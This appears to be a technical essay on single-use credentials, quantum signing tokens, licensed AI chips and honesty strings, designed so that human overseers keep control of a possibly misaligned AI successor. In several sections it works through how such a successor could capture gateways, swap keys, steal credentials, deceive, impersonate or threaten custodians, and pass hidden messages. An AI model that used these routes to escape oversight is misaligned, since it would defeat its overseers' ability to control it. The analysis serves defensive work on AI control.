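The counts are for unobfuscated circuits, which openly contain the secret that determines every coset. A real signer would have to run obfuscated versions, which are larger. Muraleedharan and colleagues seem unsure how much larger. They say in their introduction that even the most efficient obfuscation adds too much overhead for this design, but they later expect the overhead to be tolerable for the part where only a short secret needs hiding. They give no gate count for either case.

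The counts also leave out a defence against the known attacks on key generation in this simplified design. Blocking those attacks would take an extra step, which Muraleedharan and colleagues have not yet chosen or proved to work. Hiding that step would require an obfuscator for quantum circuits.

Such obfuscators exist mostly in theory. One early construction is efficient only for circuits with very few T gates, because the size of its output grows exponentially with their number. T gates are operations that take a lot of resources on error-corrected machines. Even the smallest key-generation circuit contains about 20,000 three-qubit Toffoli gates, each of which usually takes at least four T gates. Later constructions handle larger circuits, but their proofs replace part of the program with an oracle. Shmueli and Zhandry's original scheme needs only classical obfuscation, but its circuit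 would be considerably larger, and Muraleedharan and colleagues didn't count its gates.

### Logical qubits in late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer has 98 physical qubits, each a trapped ion. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) used it to run up to 94 logical qubits with a code that detects errors but can't repair them, and 48 with a code that also repairs some errors. The smallest one-shot key needs 206 logical qubits.

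In two sets of 5,000 runs with the 48 logical qubits, the researchers saw no logical errors, which puts the error rate below about 40 per million for each qubit and correction cycle. But they accepted only 62% of runs per cycle, discarding those in which the machine had detected errors it couldn't repair.

Discarding runs works for a computation that can start again, and while the overseers are still creating a key and can replace a bad one. Once the verifier has stored the public key, however, discarding the quantum state loses the credential. If 62% of stored keys survived each cycle, fewer than one in a hundred would survive ten.

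Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, avoided discarding runs by using more physical qubits for each logical one. They tested three sizes of code on Helios, with 20 correction cycles per run:

| Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical errors per million cycles |
|---|---|
| 13 | 550 |
| 37 | 38 |
| 73 | 5 |

Each larger code reduced the error rate by a factor of about 12 on average. The lowest rate is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports running a more compact code on Helios that stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones. The code's error rate was about 46 per million, and about 9 per million after the researchers discarded 0.4% of runs.

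Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. With 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, Lavasani and colleagues measured about 70 errors per million two-qubit logical operations. At that rate, the 226,000 gates for the smallest one-shot key would produce about 16 errors. Even if every gate were as reliable as a storage cycle in the 73-qubit code, each key would have about one error, and the machine would need 15,000 physical qubits instead of 98. Lavasani and colleagues also did not test T gates or Toffoli gates.

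IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit with 70 data qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates in July 2026, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026). The smallest one-shot key would take roughly 80,000 T gates. The IBM experiment discarded runs in which it detected errors, but *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) still guarantees a fidelity of only about 0.35 for the final state, where 1 would be perfect. That fidelity is useful for showing that a quantum computer can do something hard, but a signing key of that quality would often fail.

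Progress has been fast, and better error-correcting codes could reduce the number of physical qubits needed. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review, reports that a team at the company QuEra reduced the ratio of physical to logical qubits to about two to one for storage. The review still describes the step from tens to thousands of logical qubits as an enormous challenge.

### Keeping a key until December

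If the overseers create all twelve keys on 1 January and use the last one on 1 December, that key has to survive for about 29 million seconds. The physical qubits may not last nearly that long. In a machine built by Atom Computing, atoms typically stayed in their traps for only 10 to 16 seconds.

A key can last longer than the atoms that store it if the machine keeps correcting errors and replacing lost atoms. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026), by Atom Computing and collaborators, describes a machine that does both. It regularly swaps the roles of its atoms, so each is soon measured, cooled and, if necessary, replaced. Every ten cycles it refills its store of spare atoms from a cloud 30 cm below. The researchers ran up to 90 correction cycles this way, and refilling caused no significant rise in the error rate.

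The error rate was still high. A qubit can have two basic kinds of error, a flip between 0 and 1 and a flip of the sign in a superposition. With the larger of two codes, the stored information had about a 0.6% chance per cycle of one kind of logical error and a 3% chance of the other. At 3% per cycle, the stored value would be wrong about 35% of the time after 20 cycles.

The same machine did much better with a simpler code, but that code protects against only one kind of error, and a signing key needs protection against both. The researchers estimated a lifetime of 225 seconds, with an uncertainty of 33 seconds, by fitting a curve to runs of about a minute. According to the fitted curve, the stored value is wrong 32% of the time by the end of that lifetime, and the chance of error stays below 1% for only about 4.5 seconds.

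| | Time |
|---|---|
| Storage needed for the December key | 29,000,000 seconds |
| Fitted lifetime with protection against one kind of error | 225 seconds |
| Lifetime of a single atom in the same machine | 10 to 16 seconds |

The required time is about 128,000 times the fitted lifetime. Single qubits without error correction can last longer than these atoms. *Semi-Device Independent Quantum Money* (2018) cites one that stayed usable for more than ten minutes. Newer ones may do better, but even a full day would be less than 1/300 of the required time, and a signing key needs hundreds of qubits to all last that long.

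The results from Helios give a rough idea of the error rate needed to preserve a key for eleven months. If each correction cycle lasts ten milliseconds and the key has the 466 qubits required for a 256-bit digest at $\lambda = 10$, then at five errors per million cycles, one of those qubits would fail about every four seconds. To keep the chance of any failure over the eleven months to about 1%, the error rate would have to be nearly a billion times lower.

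That is more feasible than it sounds, because errors fall exponentially as the code grows. If each increase in code size kept reducing the error rate by a factor of 12, nine more increases would be enough. Each logical qubit would then need 937 physical qubits, and one stored credential would need about 440,000 physical qubits. But experiments on small codes may be a poor guide to large ones. Atom Computing warns that its error rates didn't follow a simple model over time, and that errors per operation might increase as the machine grows.

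If a chain of one-shot keys were renewed every hour, each key would have to last only 16 times the 225-second lifetime. However, each renewal requires creating one key and signing with another, which takes about 1.4 billion gates at $\lambda = 10$. A machine running one logical gate at a time, each taking a millisecond, would need 17 days per renewal. Chains therefore reduce the demands on memory only if the computer is fast enough, and every renewal adds another chance of a computing error.

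### Experiments with photons

Researchers have used photons, which are easy to prepare and measure but hard to store, to test simpler schemes related to signing tokens. *Experimental investigation of practical unforgeable quantum money* (2017) describes a "quantum credit card" made of light pulses. The equipment was similar to that for quantum key distribution, which uses photons to share secret keys. The researchers showed that their quantum states met the conditions for unforgeable money, but they read each card as it was created, so a customer couldn't have kept one to spend later.

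*Experimental preparation and verification of quantum money* (2017) reports a similar experiment that checked the money using interferometers, devices that combine beams of light. The interferometers could eventually fit on an optical chip, but the paper calls storage a daunting challenge. Neither experiment produced a token that can sign a message.

A memory for quantum money must keep photons long enough and return them often enough. *Quantum Technology for Economists* (2020) calculates that the credit-card scheme needs a memory that stores and returns at least 85% of the light. Clouds of cold atoms had already reached 90%, but they held the light for only microseconds. Other techniques held it for milliseconds or even seconds. *Semi-Device Independent Quantum Money* suggests that the storage needed for quantum money may become practical only after quantum computers and a quantum internet.

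*Practical quantum tokens without quantum memories and experimental tests* (2021) describes tokens that don't require storing quantum states. The holder has to measure the states as they arrive and keep the results as ordinary data. A later AI system that captured the device could copy those data, so such a token can't replace a stored signing key.

Certified deletion has also been carried out in the laboratory. Broadbent and Islam designed their scheme so that the parties only have to prepare and measure single qubits. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) demonstrates it with the orbital angular momentum of photons, a twist in the light that can take more than two values, so a photon can carry more than one qubit's worth of information. But deletion is most useful if the holder can keep the message for a while before deciding whether to read or delete it, which again requires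 a quantum memory. The publicly checkable version by Chung and colleagues is a theoretical result.

Photons could also act as imperfect one-time memories. The maker can encode two secret bits in one photon so that the user recovers whichever bit they choose about 85% of the time. A user reading 256 bits this way would almost never get them all right. Repeating each pair of bits over many photons would reduce these errors, but a thief could then measure some photons for one bit and the rest for the other to learn both. One-time programs built this way therefore trade reliability against security, unlike the chip-based design.

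### How far each mechanism has come

In the table below, "standardised" means a standards body has published rules for the mechanism, and "deployed" means people rely on it outside tests. "Prototype" means researchers have built a working version, "laboratory" means an experiment has shown the physical principle, and "on paper" means only designs or proofs exist.

| Mechanism | Stage | Main gap for the overseers |
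|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital signatures | Standardised, deployed | The holder can use a key again |
| One-time signatures in trees (LMS and XMSS) | Standardised, deployed mainly for firmware | The signer must keep track of used keys |
| Hash-based signatures without a counter (SLH-DSA) | Standardised | Keys are reusable by design |
| Nonces and records of used approvals | Standardised, deployed | Someone must protect the record |
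| Certified monthly keys with erasure | Standardised parts | Copies may survive, and later keys remain exposed |
| Keys split among custodians | Deployed | Old shares need reliable erasure |
| Security chips with counters (TPMs) | Standardised, deployed | Signing and counting are separate commands |
| Public ledgers | Deployed | Recent entries can disappear |
| Approval gateways and CapLease | Prototype | A captured gateway can skip the check |
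| Replicated logs such as Nimble | Prototype | Protection depends on separate, honest replicas |
| Trinkets that sign once per count | Prototype | A thief can use the remaining counts |
| Approval devices such as Countersign | Prototype on deployed hardware | There is no limit on the number of approvals |
| One-time programs on special chips | On paper, with an attempt to use existing hardware | The special chips don't exist |
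| Quantum money that only the bank can check | Laboratory | It needs long storage and can't sign |
| Certified deletion of messages | Laboratory | It needs long storage |
| Publicly checkable certified deletion | On paper | It needs long storage |
| Revocable and leased signing keys | On paper | They need a large error-corrected quantum computer |
| Quantum signing tokens | On paper | They need long storage, and public checking needs obfuscation |
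| One-shot signatures | On paper, with circuit counts | Public checking needs obfuscation, and keys need thousands of logical qubits and long storage |

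## When the verifier, the unused credentials or the people are captured

If the successor becomes administrator of the gateway that guards transfers of model weights, it can delete the step that checks approvals. Neither Lamport keys nor quantum states would then prevent an unapproved transfer. Less conspicuously, the successor could replace the gateway's twelve public keys with its own and sign an approval for every transfer. Anyone who checks the log against the gateway's list of keys would then find nothing wrong. Only an auditor who had copied the original list in January would notice the change.

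Single-use approvals therefore matter only where someone or something outside the successor's control still checks them. To stop an action, that checker must also control something the action needs. If the backup site checks approvals before it accepts weights, the successor can send the weights somewhere else. Sending them elsewhere is harder if another organisation runs the outgoing network connection and checks approvals there. An auditor can't stop a transfer, but may discover it in time to prevent the next one.

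The checker's list of keys also needs protection. Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* describes a checkpoint that verifies signed text before a language model reads it, using a "configurable trust store" of public keys. Overseers could easily replace a stolen key in such a store, but a successor with access to the settings could add its own just as easily. The alternative is to build the keys into hardware.

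### Chips that need a licence to run

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the check inside AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block does some simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has a usage allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
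2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, who signs it to approve further use. The signed nonce is the licence.
3. The block checks the licence with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. When none are left, the block stops working and the chip's computations fail.

An old licence doesn't work because the block now uses a new nonce. If a million chips had a thousand blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is below 1 in $10^{25}$.

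The chips stop by default, so a thief gains nothing by shielding them from an "off" signal. To run a chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

A successor that controlled every server in a data centre still couldn't run such chips beyond their allowance. Within the allowance it could run anything, because a licence permits an amount of computation and not a particular action. Petrie leaves licences for specific models or workloads to future work. Allowances also add up, so the authoriser has to limit how many licences each block gets. Otherwise the successor could collect a year's worth in a month. Petrie suggests that licences last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop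 the chips, but a successor could then also run them for days without a new licence.

A cluster of 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each needs ten million licences at a time, so a computer has to sign them. A successor that captured this computer's private key could license every chip indefinitely. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

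The overseers might avoid automatic signing by putting the ten million nonces in a Merkle tree and signing only its root. Each block would need extra circuitry to check the signature and the 24 hashes that connect its nonce to the root. One of the twelve credentials could then license the whole cluster for a month. The overseers would have to make sure the nonces came from the right chips, since they couldn't tell where a random number came from by looking at it.

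The design assumes that the authoriser is outside the successor's control, that every path through the chip passes through some of the blocks, and that nobody added a back door during manufacturing. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for back doors. A built-in public key is hard for the successor to replace, but the overseers can't replace it either. If someone steals the matching private key, that batch of chips will accept the thief's licences for as long as it runs. If someone destroys every copy of the private key, the chips stop for good. Keeping backups in several places makes that loss less likely but makes theft more likely.

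The proposed signature circuit uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Petrie therefore wants each chip to mix several kinds of block, ideally including one that uses no cryptography. That kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each nonce specifies 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. Guessing the 25 or so unknown bits among the next 50 would take about $2^{25}$ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second.

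Nobody has built these blocks into an AI chip. New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones, and a successor could keep using the old chips without a licence. The main adversary in Petrie's analysis is a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A successor might have more expertise than such a project and might need fewer chips.

### How many false approvals seven credentials allow

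Suppose the verifier and its record are safe, but on 1 June the successor takes the device that holds credentials six to twelve. It can use them to get seven false approvals accepted that afternoon, which leaves the overseers with no unused credentials.

As with the monthly hash-based keys, expiry slows this down if the verifier has a trustworthy clock. For a theft in month $c$ and cancellation of the remaining credentials in month $m$, the maximum is

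$$m - c + 1.$$

If the overseers cancel on 20 June, the successor gets at most one approval. If they cancel on 2 July, it gets two. If they never notice the theft, it still gets all seven by December. A theft late on 30 June would allow two approvals within a few hours.

The overseers could also give separate sets of credentials to three custodians. The verifier would carry out the sixth action only if two of the custodians had signed it with their sixth credentials. A successor that captured one custodian's device would get nothing, but one that captured two would get the full seven. The table gives the maximum for June, assuming that the overseers still control all their devices when they give real approvals:

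| Rule | False approvals, one device captured | False approvals, two devices captured | Real approvals available in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, no expiry | 7 | Not applicable | 7 |
| One device, monthly expiry | 1 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Two of three, no expiry | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Two of three, monthly expiry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Numbering the credentials limits how many approvals are possible. If the verifier accepted any two unspent credentials from different custodians, three sets of seven would allow ten approvals, because each would use only two of the 21 credentials.

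Monthly expiry limits the overseers as much as the successor. If they use June's credential for a routine transfer and an emergency follows a week later, they can't approve anything until July. Burning spare one-shot keys early has the same drawback.

The two-of-three rule has a different cost, since two custodians have to be available. Suppose that each custodian has a 10% chance of being captured during the year and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the risks are:

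| Signatures required | Successor can approve actions | Overseers can't approve an emergency action |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian, no substitute | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two custodians | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three custodians | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three custodians | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three custodians is better on both counts than relying on one. But most of the benefit against capture depends on the three devices having no shared weakness. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared weakness exposes all three, the successor's chance rises from 2.8% to about 7.7%. Three custodians who use the same model of device and the same administrator probably share such a weakness.

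Overseers can reduce the conflict with emergencies by limiting some credentials to particular actions. For example, they might keep two extra credentials that work in any month, but only to disconnect a cluster from the network. A successor that stole every unused credential in June could approve one action of its choice and two disconnections. A false disconnection might still do harm if, say, a hospital relied on the cluster, but it couldn't move any weights.

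### Deceived, threatened and imitated overseers

The successor may not need to steal anything if it can get the custodians to sign. It could send two of them the same false report that a data centre is about to flood and ask them to approve an urgent transfer of weights. The figures for two of three custodians would no longer apply, because both would be making the same mistake for the same reason. They would be safer if they got their information from different sources, at least one of which the successor couldn't edit.

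A credential also doesn't stop the successor from imitating someone else. The successor can't pose as the overseer to the verifier without her key, but it might phone her in her director's voice. A trusted approval device with its own screen would show her which action she was approving, but not whether the caller was really the director. She could insist on meeting the director in person or receiving a request signed with the director's key.

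Threats are different, because a threatened custodian knows what she is signing. Requiring two of three custodians helps, since the successor has to threaten two people, and monthly expiry limits what it can get from them at once. The overseers could also give each custodian a duress credential, like an alarm code that seems to work normally but calls the police. The verifier would appear to accept the approval while alerting the other overseers. This wouldn't work if the successor could read the verifier's list and find out which credentials are the duress ones.

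Even so, a successor that deceives or threatens the overseers can get at most seven genuine approvals before December, unless it also persuades them to issue more credentials.

### Rewards that need a signature

A thought experiment extends this problem to an AI system that acts only to collect rewards, like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. A reward counts only if a human has signed it, so the system can't reward itself by changing a number in its memory. The system is otherwise free to act in the world.

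The AI system's easiest target is now whoever holds the private key. It could show this person only its good results, install software that records her typing, or confuse her into giving the key away. It could also torture her, but she might die before revealing the key, and her colleagues might respond by withholding rewards while they still could. If the overseers split the key among the members of a board, the system has to get parts of the key from several of them.

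One objection is that people have to do something physical to give a reward. If an overseer presses a button to make a computer sign, the system can press the button itself or leave a heavy object on it, however strong the signature scheme is. The scheme would help if the overseer could compute signatures in her head, but people can't do that kind of arithmetic.

Memorised one-time phrases require no arithmetic. The overseer learns a list of phrases before anyone switches the system on, and says one aloud to give a reward. Each phrase works only once, and no computer needs to store the unused ones, because the verifier can check each phrase against its hash. But a system that could observe everything might get her to think about the next phrase and detect it from tiny movements of her throat. If so, it could capture anything a human knows or does.

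The reply to this objection is that a system still under human control wouldn't have sensors in every secure room, and one that could put them there could just as well put implants in people's brains. The defence can also be imperfect, as long as it makes cheating worth less to the system than obeying.

One-time phrases help with this because they limit what the system can steal. Suppose seven phrases are left, the system expects to earn six of them by obeying, and it gets nothing if someone catches it cheating. If $p$ is its chance of successfully stealing all seven, cheating pays only if

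$$7p > 6,$$

which means a chance above 86%. If it could instead steal a reusable key and sign a million rewards, cheating would pay with a chance of only about six in a million.

This calculation assumes the system pursues only these rewards and can't tamper with the program that counts them. A successor whose main goal was to copy itself to another data centre might give up all seven rewards.

A comment on *Why don’t we just give AI the answers?* suggests a related scheme for training. Each task has its own random string. The model succeeds either by completing the task or by getting the string signed by the operator of a bounty for escaping the model's sandbox (an isolated test environment). This would give the model a reason to exploit flaws where humans can see it. Each signature would count for only one task, so the model couldn't reuse it on another. The comment reports no experiment.

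### When the verifier is an AI system

Overseers might use another AI system as an outside verifier, for example to question a suspicious request before allowing it. That system has to be able to tell whether a message really comes from the overseers. *Being honest with AIs* (Lukas Finnveden, Redwood Research, 2025) discusses a similar problem. A developer might want to offer a misaligned model something in return for revealing its goals, but the model has little reason to believe the offer because developers routinely test models with invented situations.

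Finnveden proposes an "honesty string", a fixed text that the company promises never to use alongside a lie, except in a model's initial training data. The company would publicize the promise so that future models learn about it from that data. It would then filter the string out of users' messages and most employees' messages, and let it through only after checking that the message is honest.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which the research group describes as a rough first attempt, works out the details. A pair of tags marks where the honest statement begins and ends. Only designated administrators may use the tags, and the security team filters the tags and similar strings out of everyone else's inputs. The company logs every known use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter. The policy makes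 an exception for models that must withstand any possible input. The company may test these models with false statements inside the tags, but must first train them not to trust the tags.

Both proposals reuse the same marker and are meant to stop users and employees from misusing it. Finnveden accepts that some employees would have enough access to get around the filter. A successor that controlled the filter could find the marker in a log and attach it to any number of lies. For instance, it might tell the AI verifier that the overseers had approved a transfer by telephone.

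Finnveden doubts that it would help to sign each honest message and teach the model the public key, because he knows of no signature scheme that a language model could check in a single pass through its network. The model would have to use an external tool, and protecting that tool may be about as hard as protecting the filter. Forethought sees the same difficulty with the simpler idea of keeping the string secret and publishing only its hash. The company could fake the output of the tool that computes the hash, and so could a successor that controlled the company's servers.

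It may be possible to avoid the tool. Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, worked out how large a transformer, the usual kind of language model, would have to be to compute a hash internally. They translated small versions of Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard, into layers of simple gates. Each of Keccak's rounds took six layers, plus two for input and output, so 24 rounds take

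$$6 \times 24 + 2 = 146$$

layers. They confirmed this figure for a version with a quarter of SHA-3's word size. In their constructions a transformer needs at least one layer for each layer of gates. By their formula, the widest layer for full-size SHA-3 would have 17,600 gates.

A Lamport signature would suit such a model because the model could compute the 256 hashes side by side, which would need a much wider computation but hardly any more layers. Domunco and colleagues designed their networks by hand, though, and nobody knows whether ordinary training could teach a model to do this. They studied the question because earlier work found that a model able to compute such a hash could exchange hidden messages with other AI systems. The ability that would let an AI verifier check signatures without help might therefore also let it conspire with the successor.

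A model that could check signatures unaided would still be safe only if the successor couldn't change it. The public key would be part of what the model had learned, so a successor that could retrain the model could replace the key.

### What single use would add to an honesty string

Suppose the overseers replace the string with twelve numbered credentials, each of which they can use once to sign a statement as honest. Each signature covers the whole statement, including the date and the model it is meant for. A successor that found a used credential in a log couldn't attach it to a lie, although ordinary reusable signatures would prevent this too. Single use also limits the damage from theft, because a successor that stole the seven remaining credentials in June could sign at most seven lies, while one that stole a reusable key could sign as many as it liked.

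A small stock would also encourage the overseers to save these statements for important occasions. Forethought wants companies to use the tags rarely, and doesn't want models to treat a message without them as a probable lie. That would be hard to avoid if every real task had a tag and no test did. With only twelve statements a year, most real tasks would not have one.

A language model can't reliably enforce single use, because it normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others. A successor system could show the same signed statement to a thousand copies of the model, and none would have a record of its earlier use. Asking the model for a fresh nonce doesn't solve this, because whoever runs the model can routinely restart it from an earlier point and make it repeat an old nonce, as with a restored virtual machine.

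Replay does less harm if a statement stays true wherever it appears. "On 3 June we promised this model 1,000 hours of computing time if it reports a flaw by 30 June" is much safer than "We are not recording this conversation", which might be false the next day. To stop replay completely, the overseers would need to keep a record of used statements outside the model, and the model would have to read it through a tool that the successor might control.

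They could instead have a separate gateway check each statement before the model sees it, as it would check an approval. This is probably the most practical arrangement for an AI verifier that the overseers run themselves, but the successor can then deceive the model by capturing the gateway.

An outside organisation could run that gateway or hold a second key. A comment on *Being honest with AIs* suggests that technically skilled groups that have committed not to develop AI models could act as neutral arbiters between AI systems and the people who make them. If every honest statement needed such a group's signature as well as the overseers', a successor that captured the developer would also have to deceive the arbiters to produce one.
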